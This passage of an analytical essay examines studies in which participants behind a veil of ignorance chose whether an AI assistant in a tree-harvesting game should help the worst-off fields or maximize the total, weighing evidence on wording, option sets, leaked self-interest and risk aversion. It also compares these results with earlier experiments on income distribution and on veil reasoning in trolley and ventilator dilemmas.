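Study 3 taught participants the principles through videos but kept the descriptive labels. It provides evidence that people weren't choosing on the label alone, because they had seen which fields the AI went to and could tell the principles apart. The veil effect was about the same size as in study 2, where participants saw bar charts. Nobody has tried the videos with neutral labels, so it remains unclear whether seeing the AI help someone can have the same effect as the descriptive labels.

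The best evidence that a veil can work without moral wording comes from a laboratory experiment that was not about AI. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) varied both the veil and the wording. Participants could leave two people's payments unchanged or take an option that gave the decider more money and the other person less. For some decisions, participants knew they were the decider. For others, they read that they had an equal chance of being in either role, and chose before finding out which one they had.

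Half of the decisions used only the letters X and Y for the options. The rest described a seller who could sell a defective good to a buyer. The market wording made people more selfish overall, but the veil reduced selfish choices by about the same proportion under both wordings.

This shows that people can respond to a veil without a moral label, but not that they would do so in study 5, where the choice was different. Taking money from someone is a more familiar wrong than failing to help the worst-off member of a group, and people can recognize it from the payments alone. The comparison was also more likely to show an effect of the veil, because everyone who knew their role in Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's experiment stood to gain from the selfish option. In the AI assistance studies, about half of those who knew their position had a sparse field and stood to gain from the prioritarian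 principle. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's participants also made decisions both with and without the veil, so they could more easily notice what the researchers were varying.

Experimenter demand is a poor explanation for the veil effect. Each participant in the AI assistance studies saw only one condition, so they could not tell that the researchers were comparing people who knew their field with people who didn't. Wording could still inflate the effect if it sways people behind the veil more than the others. But there is no good evidence that it does, and the reconstructed result of study 5 is close to those of the large studies with descriptive labels. It seems more likely than not that the veil would also raise prioritarian choices under neutral wording, though perhaps by less.

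An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning both the labels people see and whether they choose behind the veil. If neutral labels removed the effect completely, about 1,000 people for each set of labels would probably be enough to show that, judging by the precision of study 2. If neutral labels only halved the effect on the log-odds scale, it would take about 4,000 for each set, compared with the 196 people in study 5.

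### How much of the majority could be wording?

The labels could affect the share of people who favour the worst off much more than they affect the veil effect, because a label that influences both conditions equally still raises the share in each. In Tappin and Capraro's experiment, wording that favoured one option and wording that favoured the other produced results about 1.2 apart in log-odds. The AI assistance studies used moral wording for only one option, so half that difference, about 0.6, is a more sensible rough guess at how much the prioritarian label added.

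This guess about the wording's effect could be too high, because "disadvantaged" is less of an instruction than "be fair". It could also be too low, because a label about collecting as many trees as possible may sound greedy to some people.

With a push of 0.6, a majority behind the veil would still choose the prioritarian principle under neutral wording only if about 65% or more had chosen it with the descriptive label. If the veiled share in study 1 was almost 75%, as the chart in DeepMind's announcement suggests, removing the label would lower it to about 62% with a push of 0.6, or about 47% with the full 1.2. The share may have been lower in the large studies, since their veil effects were smaller. If it was 60%, even the smaller push would leave only about 45%.

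## Would people still favour the worst off with other options or a different problem?

Participants in the AI assistance studies could choose only between the maximization principle and the prioritarian principle, so anyone who disliked maximization had one alternative. People who chose the prioritarian principle may have wanted the AI to put the worst off first, or may just have wanted it not to ignore them, and their choice alone doesn't show which.

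The fields of the invented group again yield 2, 4, 10 and 12 trees. If the AI harvests twice as fast in the dense fields, in one round it can add 6 trees to the sparse fields, 12 to the dense ones, or some mixture. Participants in the AI assistance studies could choose only between the kinds of rule in the top and bottom rows.

| Rule for the AI | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Lowest | Average |
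|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the sparse fields | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Add the same number of trees to every field | 4 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Spend the same time in every field | 3.5 | 5.5 | 13 | 15 | 3.5 | 9.25 |
| Bring everyone up to 4 trees, then harvest as much as possible | 4 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Help the dense fields | 2 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 10 |

The rule that brings everyone up to 4 trees is a *floor principle*, which maximizes the average once everyone has a guaranteed minimum. Compared with helping only the dense fields, it lowers the total harvest by 2 trees and doubles the smallest harvest. Helping only the sparse fields lowers the total by another 4 trees and raises the smallest harvest by only 1 more, though field 2 also gets 3 more. Someone who voted for the prioritarian principle because 2 trees seemed too few might well prefer the floor principle.

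Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing a longer list of principles. They suggest "hybrid" ones that combine a guaranteed return for the worst off with maximization, and two based on equality, "provide equal benefits to everyone" and "spend equal time assisting everyone". Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI assistant yet, so the best evidence on a longer list comes from experiments about income.

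### Four principles instead of two

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put groups of five students behind a veil of ignorance and had them choose how to distribute income. The students came from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. A booklet introduced them to four principles:

- Maximize the lowest income, which was the researchers' version of Rawls's difference principle.
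- Maximize the average income, which was their version of Harsanyi's view.
- Maximize the average once everyone has a guaranteed minimum (the floor principle).
- Maximize the average while keeping the gap between the richest and the poorest below a limit.

Anyone who wanted a minimum or a limit on the gap had to name an amount. The booklet also said that other principles were possible, and groups could propose their own.

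In the standard version, the students ranked the four principles right after reading about them. They then studied worked examples and had to pass a test before ranking the principles again. Next, they played four practice rounds for money. In each round, a student picked a principle, and that choice selected one of several income distributions. The student then drew a slip from a bag to find out which of five income classes they were in, and was paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what that class would have received under the other principles.

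After a third ranking, the group discussed which principle should govern a final round with higher stakes. The students did not know which income distributions the researchers had prepared for that round. The discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average and ended only when everyone agreed to stop. The group then voted by secret ballot on the principles two at a time, and adopted one only if it won unanimously against every rival. If no principle did, the researchers would pick a distribution at random. Finally, each student ranked the principles again.

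Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, 63 chose the floor principle. Only one chose to maximize the lowest income.

| Principle | Students' first choice at the start | Just before discussion | After the group's decision | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest income | 10% | 7% | 4% | 1 |
| Maximize the average | 20% | 26% | 19% | 10 |
| Floor principle | 57% | 57% | 70% | 63 |
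| Limit the gap | 13% | 10% | 7% | 7 |

The group results exaggerate how much people agreed. Every member ranked the winning principle first in only 20 of the 76 groups that reached the required unanimous decision. A unanimity rule favours whatever most people like and the rest can accept, which helps to explain why 78% of groups chose a principle that 57% of students ranked first. Participants in the AI assistance studies decided alone, so the students' own rankings before the discussion are a better comparison. Even in those rankings, no more than 10% put the lowest income first.

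In sessions with a discussion and a shared decision, the share of students who put the floor principle first rose from 57% to 70%. The discussion and shared decision probably caused this rise, rather than unintended cues from the researchers, though some students may have been going along with their group. In another version of the experiment, the researchers announced that a floor of $9,900 would apply and held no discussion. This was about as clear a cue as they could give, but of the 50 students with complete rankings, 25 put the floor principle first before the announcement and 25 did so afterward.

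A liking for compromise can't fully explain why the floor was popular. People often pick the option in the middle, but limiting the gap was also a compromise, and few students wanted it.

### If the students had had only two options

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students might even have rejected the prioritarian principle in a straight choice against maximization. The researchers scored the students' complete rankings by giving a principle 30 points for each first place, 20 for each second, 10 for each third and none for last. Just before the groups decided, maximizing the average income had a mean score of 16.4, and maximizing the lowest income had a mean score of 8.2. This gap of nearly a full rank suggests that most of these students would have chosen to maximize the average, although mean scores like these are also possible if a narrow majority preferred to maximize the lowest income.

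That is the opposite of the majority that Weidinger and colleagues report. The two experiments did not ask quite the same thing, however, and the price of helping the worst off looks like one important difference. In the sample problem that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students worked through, maximizing the lowest income selected the distribution on the right:

| Income class | With a floor of $14,000 | Maximizing the lowest income |
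|---|---|---|
| High | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $14,000 | $15,000 |

The poorest class gains $1,000, and the three richest classes lose between $2,000 and $10,000. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the poorest class made up only a tenth of the population, so few people share in the gain, although the students did not know the exact proportions. In the harvesting game, by contrast, the AI divided its help between two of the four fields under either principle, so a participant behind the veil had the same chance of receiving help whichever principle they chose.

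The AI's help was also a windfall. Under the prioritarian principle, people with dense fields got no extra trees, but they kept everything they had harvested. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students talked about redistribution as something somebody has to pay for. One wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry". Many worried that a high floor would discourage people from working, even though a random draw decided everyone's income in the standard sessions. They were evidently thinking about real economies as well as the game. Those worries apply less to the harvesting game, where people could hardly make their own fields sparser to attract the AI.

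For these reasons, a rule that puts the worst off first would probably win more than 10% of first choices in a harvesting game with four options, but it would be unlikely to keep a majority. A floor removes the main objection to pure maximization, that it leaves some people with very little, and takes less from everyone else than putting the worst off first does.

The floor principle can come close to the prioritarian one, depending on the level of the floor. One student pointed out that a very high floor comes close to maximizing the lowest income. Among the 61 groups that set a floor as a simple dollar amount, the floors ran from $2,000 to $24,000, with a median of $12,000. The average at each North American site was a little above $10,000, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated as a rough poverty line, while the Polish groups averaged almost $20,000. Groups whose members were more in favour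 of redistribution set higher floors, and those attitudes accounted for 44% of the variation. So groups that all chose a minimum still disagreed a great deal about how much the worst off should get. An experiment that offered an AI with a guaranteed minimum would need to ask participants to name the minimum, because otherwise "most people chose the floor" could describe people who want very different things.

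Unlike the AI assistance studies, these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the veil, because every group that chose a principle did so behind it and there was no comparison group of people who knew their positions. The experiments do cast doubt on the strict form of the claim that most people behind a veil favour the worst off.

Simulated participants may be an unreliable way to test the missing options, because in one study their choices depended heavily on the language model used. Deck and colleagues reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with language models, which they told to behave like college students and debate the four principles for imaginary money. With Google's Gemini models, 29 of 33 groups chose the floor principle and none chose to maximize the lowest income. With three Chinese models, 15 groups chose the floor and 14 chose to maximize the lowest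 income. With models from OpenAI and xAI, 21 groups chose the floor and 4 chose to maximize the lowest income.

The agents' choices also depended on the language of their instructions. In English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on the floor principle. In Spanish, 17 did, and 15 reached no agreement. None of this is evidence about what people want, and a team that used such agents to predict human choices could get a different answer by switching models or translating the instructions.

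### When the veil favours the larger number

Changing the problem can matter as much as changing the options. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Participants who first thought about a dilemma from behind a veil and then answered an ordinary version of it chose the utilitarian option, the one with the greatest total benefit, more often than people who had not done the veil exercise.

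In the footbridge dilemma, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes one person off a bridge into its path. The other cases were a medical dilemma, a policy for driverless cars, and a decision about whether to send a real donation to a more effective charity or a less effective one. Huang and colleagues also tested other explanations. They concluded that the effect depends on impartial thinking and isn't explained by anchoring on an earlier answer, reasoning about probabilities, or taking other people's perspectives in general.

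In an earlier conference poster, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2017) described their first results as "contrary to the Rawlsian account". But the finding that the veil makes people more utilitarian is compatible with the finding that it makes them put the worst off first, because the footbridge dilemma doesn't force people to choose between helping the worst off and doing the most good overall.

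If you have an equal chance of being any of the six people on the bridge and the track, your probability of surviving is 5/6 if someone pushes the person off the bridge and 1/6 if nobody does. A chooser who wants the best prospects for themselves, as Harsanyi assumed, will therefore favour pushing. The worst outcome is death either way, so maximin gives no reason to save the one person instead of the five. The chooser's attitude to risk makes no difference, because each person either lives or dies, and anyone who wants to live prefers the better odds.

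The harvesting game differs from a choice between saving five people and saving one. In the game, helping the dense fields produces more trees but leaves somebody with a smaller harvest than they could have had. A person can want to save five people instead of one and want an AI to help the sparse fields without contradicting themselves.

*Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, by Greene, Huang and Bazerman, argues that the findings support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. The findings may count against a rule that forbids pushing someone off a bridge, but they don't show that impartial people would sacrifice the poorest member of a group for a larger total, because the footbridge dilemma doesn't include that choice.

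The driverless-car experiment is relevant because a driverless car is also an AI system. The usual dilemma is whether the car should save the largest number of people even if that means sacrificing its own passenger. Veil reasoning moved people toward the greater good, so it is risky to summarize the AI assistance studies as showing that people behind a veil want "AI" to put the worst off first. They may want that from an assistant that hands out extra help but want something different from a car that is about to crash.

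Sometimes it isn't clear who the worst off are. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues ran two preregistered studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 414 and 1,276 participants, on whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger or an older patient. Asking people to choose a policy as if they didn't know their own age shifted their preferences toward saving the younger patient. The shift was largest among older participants, who went from opposing that policy to supporting it.

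The design resembles the AI assistance studies more closely than the footbridge dilemma does, because the veil hides a position in which people have a personal stake. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the younger patient, who usually has more years to gain. Someone who puts the worst off first could reach the same answer by reasoning that a person who dies young has had the least life. Someone else could call the older patient worse off for being frailer. Participants in the harvesting game didn't face this question, because they could see which fields had the fewest trees. People choosing a rule for an AI that allocates hospital beds would first have to decide what makes one patient worse off than another.

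### What does helping the worst off cost?

In the harvesting game, the two principles conflict, and how people choose between them should depend on how much the group loses by helping the worst off. In the invented group from earlier, the AI can always add 3 trees to each sparse field, 6 in total. The table below varies how many trees it could have added to the dense fields instead. The last three columns show what three kinds of people behind the veil would choose if they thought each field had a one-in-four chance of being theirs.

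| Trees the AI could add to the dense fields | Total lost by helping the sparse fields | Loss per tree the sparse fields gain | Cares only about the smallest harvest | Cares only about the total | Values every doubling of a harvest equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Sparse | Either | Sparse |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | Sparse | Dense | Sparse |
| 18 | 12 | 2 | Sparse | Dense | Sparse |
| 30 | 24 | 4 | Sparse | Dense | Dense |

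The chooser in the last column gives extra but limited weight to small harvests. They switch to the dense fields when each tree for the sparse fields means the group gives up about three others. When the group gives up fewer, they vote exactly like someone who cares only about the smallest harvest. If all the participants in an experiment face the same moderate trade-off, the researchers can't tell these two people apart, even though they would disagree about many real policies.

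Weidinger and colleagues describe no experiment in which they deliberately varied how many trees the group gave up to help the worst off. In study 3, they used two layouts of trees and several recorded paths for the AI, but only to stop the quirks of any single layout or path from affecting the results. They also don't report how many trees the group gave up under the prioritarian principle, so we can't tell whether a majority would still favour the worst off if that loss doubled.

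Researchers could easily test this by showing each veiled participant a series of charts in which the group loses more and more by helping the sparse fields, and recording when the person stops choosing to help them. If most people never stopped, that would be good evidence for strict priority. If support fell as the group's loss grew, that would mean people give the worst off extra weight without always putting them first. The second result seems much more likely, because few of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students wanted to maximize the lowest income when a small gain at the bottom came with large losses elsewhere.

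### Is the preference about AI at all?

Every participant in the AI assistance studies chose a rule for "an AI". Study 4 told people that their fellow group members were bots, but the helper was still an AI. No condition had a human helper or a neutral one, such as a pool of spare trees to share out. Behind the veil, 70% of people chose to help the sparse fields, but perhaps just as many would have chosen this if the helper had been a hired farmhand.

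People might favour the worst off either more or less strongly when the helper is a machine rather than a person. They might expect a machine to be stricter about fairness, since a person can have friends in the group. Or they might see a machine as a tool for producing things and want to use it where it produces most. The helper might also make no difference, if people thought only about the fields and trees and didn't care who did the harvesting.

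Ownership could also matter. Nobody in the game had bought the AI or had a special claim to it. If the person with the densest field had paid for it, many participants would probably have felt that it should help that person. Weidinger and colleagues list ownership among the factors future experiments should vary, along with how capable the AI is and whether it works in healthcare, education or manufacturing. They told Dolan that they had asked about AI "under very specific circumstances" and would like to see what happens with other applications.

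If people apply their ordinary views about sharing to an AI's help, designers can still learn from those views. But earlier research on sharing would then be relevant to AI too, including the findings that are less favourable to the prioritarian principle. Weidinger and colleagues present their results as extending earlier findings about wealth to AI, and the same reasoning would extend the finding that the floor principle is popular.

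A direct test would need only a small change to the instructions. Half of the participants could read that the helper is an AI and the other half that it is a farmhand, while the fields, charts and principles stayed the same for everyone.

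## What can people behind the veil still know about their own advantage?

An experimental veil hides one fact about participants from them, but they still know everything else about themselves. If this knowledge helps them work out whether they are likely to end up ahead, they can vote for their own benefit while appearing impartial. Caution under known odds is different, because someone who knows only that they are equally likely to get any field may want protection against a sparse one but can't tailor the rule to their own case.

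Participants behind a veil can still know something about their own advantage in at least three ways. They may pick up clues about the position the researchers have assigned them. They may know how good they are at the task. And if the question is about the real world, they know their own age, income and health.

### Could participants guess their field?

In the AI assistance studies, fields were assigned at random, so a participant's background did not affect their chance of getting a sparse one. Veiled participants also had not played an earlier round that might have revealed their field.

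Study 3 might be an exception. Participants practised the controls in a tutorial before they heard about the AI or the principles. If the practice field was as sparse or as dense as the one they would later play in, some may have guessed correctly whether they would be advantaged. Weidinger and colleagues don't describe the trees in the tutorial.

Random assignment makes leaks of this kind easy to check for. If nothing leaked, people behind the veil who later got a sparse field should have chosen the prioritarian principle about as often as those who got a dense one. A difference larger than chance would produce would mean that some of them had some idea which field they would get. The article doesn't report this comparison, but the deposited data should allow it, since reproducing the main analysis requires each participant's condition, field and choice.

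Study 2 is large enough to detect a serious leak of information through the veil. In the invented figures used earlier, 80% of people who know they have a sparse field choose the prioritarian principle, compared with 20% of those who know they have a dense one. If a quarter of the veiled participants had correctly guessed their field and voted like these people, support for the principle would be 15 percentage points higher among veiled participants with sparse fields than among those with dense ones. Study 2 had roughly 390 people behind the veil, so the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points. Pooling all five studies would reduce it to between 5 and 6 points.

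### Does it matter how well you play?

Ability could matter only in study 3, the video game, where the tutorial gave participants some idea of how well they could play. Skill and effort clearly affected the results. Of the 707 people analyzed, 421 harvested more than the person in the next richer field or less than the person in the next poorer one, so Weidinger and colleagues had to drop them from the test of participants' second choice.

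Even so, participants could infer little from their own skill about which principle would benefit them, because the AI chose whom to help based on field, regardless of how well each person played.

A clumsy participant had more to fear from a sparse field than an expert did. Three extra trees would quadruple the harvest of someone who could gather only 1 tree there, but would increase the harvest of someone who could gather 6 by only half. Some slow players may also have thought they were the "most disadvantaged" to be helped under the prioritarian label.

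To test for this, researchers could check whether veiled participants who did badly in the tutorial chose the prioritarian principle more often. The article doesn't say whether the public data include tutorial harvests. The main-round harvest is a poor substitute because participants played that round after choosing, and their choice determined whether the AI was clearing trees from the same field.

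Even a clear difference between good and bad players wouldn't prove that self-interest influenced their choices, since good players may sincerely believe that people deserve what they harvest. In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) designed an experiment to separate such motives by varying whether unequal incomes were earned or arbitrary, how uncertain participants were about their own pre-tax income, and whether redistribution affected the decision-maker. In the harvesting game, researchers could similarly ask people who had finished the tutorial to choose a principle for a group they would not join. If good players favoured maximization as strongly for that group, self-interest would not be the reason.

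### When the veil is imaginary

Participants' real circumstances hardly matter in a game about trees, because their actual wealth has no effect on their field. Their questionnaire answers on age and gender would allow a partial check of this, but Weidinger and colleagues describe no questions about income or health.

People voting on the rules for a real AI system would know a great deal about how those rules would affect them. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, repeat the objection that no real decision-maker can be behind a veil like Rawls's. They also point out that institutions do hide information successfully, as when orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen. But the screen hides the musician from the jury, while Rawls's veil would have to hide facts about the voters from the voters themselves. A 70-year-old voter can only imagine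 not knowing their age.

The ventilator experiments by Huang and colleagues show how well imagination can work. Their American participants, who knew their own age, read about a hospital with one ventilator left. Staff were preparing a 65-year-old patient for the machine when a 25-year-old arrived. Whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80.

All participants judged whether the doctor could acceptably give the ventilator to the younger patient. Those in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. They read that if the older patient got the ventilator, they would have a 50% chance of being 65 and living another 15 years, and a 50% chance of dying at 25. If the younger patient got it, they would have a 50% chance of dying at 65, and a 50% chance of being 25 and living another 55 years. They then said what they would want for themselves.

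The larger of the two experiments had 1,256 people in its main analysis, slightly fewer than the 1,276 that the researchers had aimed for.

| Participant's age | Judged it acceptable, no veil exercise | Judged it acceptable after the veil exercise | Wanted it for the younger patient during the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

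Without the exercise, people's moral judgments matched their own interests, and the youngest group was twice as likely as the oldest to accept saving the younger patient. After the exercise, the age groups gave nearly identical judgments, even though the veil did not hide anything from them.

However, people's real age seems to have influenced their answers during the exercise itself, even though they were supposed to ignore it. Everyone behind the imagined veil had the same chances, but 83% of the youngest group wanted the ventilator to go to the younger patient, compared with 62% of the oldest. The odds of that answer were about three times as high in the youngest group as in the oldest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3).

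The evidence on older people is also limited. The researchers excluded half of the people aged 60 or over in the veil group for failing a comprehension check, compared with about one in nine of the older people who did no exercise. Only 37 older people remained in the veil group, and the 95% interval for the share who accepted saving the younger patient after the exercise runs from 46% to 76%. With everyone included, 63% of the youngest and 55% of the oldest accepted it after the exercise, and the difference was still not significant.

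Age could also predict people's answers for reasons other than self-interest. Older people may care more about waiting one's turn. Huang and colleagues mention scarce vaccines, a case that could help separate the two explanations. Producing the greatest benefit can mean vaccinating older people first, because the disease is more dangerous for them. If older participants behind an imagined veil supported the greatest benefit for vaccines but "first come, first served" for ventilators, self-interest would be the more likely explanation. If they supported "first come, first served" for both, they would seem to be following a principle.

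A citizens' panel could use a real veil if it voted before anyone knew some important fact, such as which districts would get an AI service first, but its members might guess that fact. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that selected patients for extra care without any information about their race. It used past healthcare costs as a measure of illness, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated their needs. Panel members could similarly use what they know about their district to estimate its place in the queue.

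### Picturing yourself in the car

Bruno et al. tested what happens when people behind a veil know more about their own position. In their first study, 239 Italians considered a driverless car with one passenger, heading toward three pedestrians and unable to stop. They chose among three rules, which had neutral names and differed only in each person's chance of survival.

| Rule | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
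|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

Participants made the choice three times. The first time, they saw the percentages without knowing which person each one belonged to. The second time, they saw the labels but did not know their own role. The third time, half learned that they were the passenger and half that they were pedestrian 1.

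| Rule chosen | No labels | Labels, own role hidden | Knows they are the passenger | Knows they are a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 4% | 6% | 28% | 5% |
| Save the most people | 64% | 52% | 28% | 72% |
| Maximin | 33% | 42% | 44% | 23% |

Once people knew whether they were a passenger or a pedestrian, many chose the rule that protected them. Across both groups, 50% chose to save the most people, almost the same as the 52% who did so when they saw the labels but not their role, because the two groups' self-interested choices cancelled out. A group's overall vote can therefore look impartial even when many of its members are not, so a test for leakage has to compare people whose interests differ.

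The labels alone moved choices toward those that passengers made. Participants' chances of being the passenger hadn't changed, so the labels should have made no difference to someone who only wanted to survive. Bruno et al. suggest that the labels encouraged people to share the risk more evenly. Leakage could also explain the shift. About 88% of participants had a driving licence, and they may have found it easier to picture themselves in the car than in front of it. For someone who expects to be the passenger, maximin offers a 42% chance of survival, against 1% under the rule that saves the most people. But leakage can't explain why a third of participants chose maximin before they saw any labels. Unless they misread the figures, they gave up more than 22 percentage points of their own average chance of survival.

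Researchers could compare the licence holders with the 28 people who had no licence, but the comparison would be rough because that group is so small. The labels may not have mattered much anyway. In a follow-up with 76 people, Bruno et al. randomized the order of the scenarios, and the difference between the two veils was no longer significant.

Randomizing the order also meant some people judged a crash from a known role before going behind the veil. Support for maximin behind the veil was higher in the follow-up, at 51% without labels and 57% with them. Bruno et al. think the order was responsible, because people had already seen information the veil was supposed to hide. But the follow-up also used new scenarios and recruited unpaid volunteers through social networks, so the cause is uncertain. The AI assistance studies avoided this problem by having veiled participants choose before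 they had held any position.

### Which way does leakage push the result?

Leakage usually makes the veil effect look smaller than it is. Veiled participants who work out their position behave like people in the known-position condition, so the two conditions become more alike. In the earlier example, the known-position share was 50% and the veiled share was 72%. If a quarter of the veiled participants discovered their field, the veiled share would fall to about 67% and the odds ratio would fall from 2.6 to 2.0.

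Researchers can check whether self-interest leaks through the veil by adding a group with no stake in the outcome. *Whether Modulating the Activity of the Temporalparietal Junction Alters Distribution Decisions* reports an experiment that did this with three income groups. Among participants who received only sham brain stimulation, choices behind the veil did not differ significantly from those made as an outside planner. In both cases, people gave less to the highest-income group than when they knew their own position. This is consistent with little self-interest leaking through, although other experiments have found that planners and veiled participants choose differently. The AI assistance studies had no planner group.

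Leakage can exaggerate support for the worst off if many people in the sample expect, rightly or wrongly, to be disadvantaged. Suppose that 50% of people in the known-position condition choose the prioritarian principle, but only 45% of veiled people with no expectations about their field would. If a quarter of the veiled participants felt sure they would get a sparse field, and 80% of them voted for the principle, the veiled share would rise to 54%. The known-position share would not change, because people in that condition know their actual field. The odds ratio would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, so a veil that made people slightly less prioritarian would appear to make them more so.

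To detect this problem, researchers would have to ask veiled participants which field they expected, and Weidinger and colleagues don't report doing so. Comparing participants by their actual field would not reveal it, because their expectations would be unrelated to the field they got. With random assignment, only general pessimism could produce the bias, so the bias is probably small in the AI assistance studies. It could be much larger in a public vote on real AI systems, where people may have good reasons to expect to lose out. The organizers could ask voters beforehand whether they expect to gain or lose from the system, and check whether the two groups vote differently.

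## Is the choice concern for others or insurance for oneself?

Someone who cares only about their own bonus may still choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, because it protects them if they get a sparse field. Their choice depends on the harvests and on how much they dislike risk. In this invented example, they have a one-in-four chance of getting each field.

| Rule for the AI | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Average | Equally good certain harvest, for a person with logarithmic utility |
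|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
| Maximization | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 | 45 | 32.2 |

A risk-neutral person would choose maximization because its average is higher. Harvests of 20 and 60 are equally likely under both rules, so the choice is between an equal chance of 30 or 40 trees and, under maximization, an equal chance of 10 or 90. But many selfish people would choose the 30 or 40 to avoid the risk of getting only 10.

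A person with logarithmic utility values every doubling of their harvest equally. For them, the prioritarian principle is as good as a guaranteed 34.6 trees and maximization is as good as a guaranteed 32.2, so they choose the prioritarian principle even if they don't care about the other three players.

Economists often describe the people in between with constant relative risk aversion, in which a harvest of *x* trees has the utility

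*x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The number *r* measures how much the person dislikes risk. It is 0 for a risk-neutral person, and as it approaches 1 the person chooses like someone with logarithmic utility. In this example, people switch from maximization to the prioritarian principle when *r* is about 0.75.

That is not especially cautious. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, asked people to choose between lotteries and between imagined societies, and found a median *r* of between 2 and 3. If people were as risk-averse about trees, most would choose the prioritarian principle purely for their own sake. The AI assistance studies would then show that people want help in case they end up the worst off, and would provide little evidence about whether people want an AI to help somebody else.

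### Can anyone be that cautious about pennies?

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin identified a problem with this kind of explanation. In the standard theory, people judge a gamble by how wealthy it would leave them, and a small gamble makes almost no difference to their wealth. Rabin showed that if the theory explained why people turn down small gambles, they would have to be far more cautious about large ones than almost anyone is. According to the theory, someone who would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however wealthy they were, would also turn down one between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, no matter how large.

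The stakes in the AI assistance studies were far smaller. Suppose a harvest of 90 trees would have paid the full £1.50 bonus. In the invented example, the prioritarian principle then costs a selfish person 12.5p on average. If they have £10,000 and an *r* of 2.5, the extra safety is worth less than a hundredth of a penny to them. They would need an *r* of more than 12,000 to choose the prioritarian principle as insurance, and someone that cautious would refuse to risk 60p on a coin toss that could win them a billion pounds.

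The usual reply is that people judge small gambles without considering the rest of their money. Rabin himself thought this habit, together with a strong dislike of losses, explained caution about small sums better than the standard theory did. A participant who thinks only about the game may see 10 trees as a disaster, and an *r* of 0.75 applied to the trees alone is ordinary. So Rabin's argument is a good reason to doubt the standard theory of small gambles, but it doesn't rule out insurance as a motive.

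People do pay to avoid small risks in the laboratory. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, gave students a lottery with a top prize of €12 and let them move money from the good outcome to the bad one, losing half of what they moved. Even so, 68% of them bought some protection. Rawls had a different reason for caution. *Biases in choices about fairness* explains that he thought it rational to be highly risk-averse when one's whole place in society is at stake, and the stakes in the tree-harvesting game were far smaller than that.

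### Does fairness predict the choice better?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness matters more than caution. In study 1, participants' attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether their explanations mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2%. These percentages are values of Nagelkerke's R², which measures how much a piece of information improves predictions of who chose what.

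The gap is less decisive than it looks, because participants explained their choices only after making them, and someone who had picked the prioritarian principle out of caution could easily call it fair.

Suppose that 72% of veiled participants choose the prioritarian principle and that all of them do so as insurance. Suppose also that, when asked why, 75% of them say their choice was fair, as do 5% of those who chose maximization. Fairness would then "explain" about 53% of the variation in choices, even though it had not influenced anyone's choice.

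The same habit could make people mention fairness more often behind the veil. If 50% of people who know their position choose the prioritarian principle, and people in both conditions explain their choices in the way just described, the odds of mentioning fairness would be about 1.9 times as high behind the veil, not far below the 2.2 and 2.3 in studies 1 and 2. So most of the veil's effect on mentions of fairness could arise simply because more participants behind the veil had a prioritarian choice to explain.

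Weidinger and colleagues quote a participant who hadn't known which field they would get and so "figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This person may well have cared about fairness, but "might as well" suggests they could have voted for their own benefit if they had known how.

The measure of risk attitudes has the opposite problem, because a person's general willingness to take risks may have little to do with how they feel about a few trees. Someone who drives too fast may still want a safe bonus. If the questionnaire answers had a correlation of 0.3 with caution about trees, caution that explained 70% of the variation would appear to explain about 6%.

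Even a perfect measure of risk attitudes would predict little about people's choices if almost everyone were cautious enough to want insurance. In the invented example, people whose *r* is 1 and people whose *r* is 3 all choose the prioritarian principle. Knowing who is more cautious wouldn't help predict their choices, even though they would all be choosing out of caution.

The two percentages therefore can't show which motive matters more. Researchers could get better evidence by measuring caution with a gamble over the same numbers of trees. They could also ask about fairness before participants choose, though this might prompt people to think about fairness when they otherwise wouldn't.

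### Why be fair to a bot?

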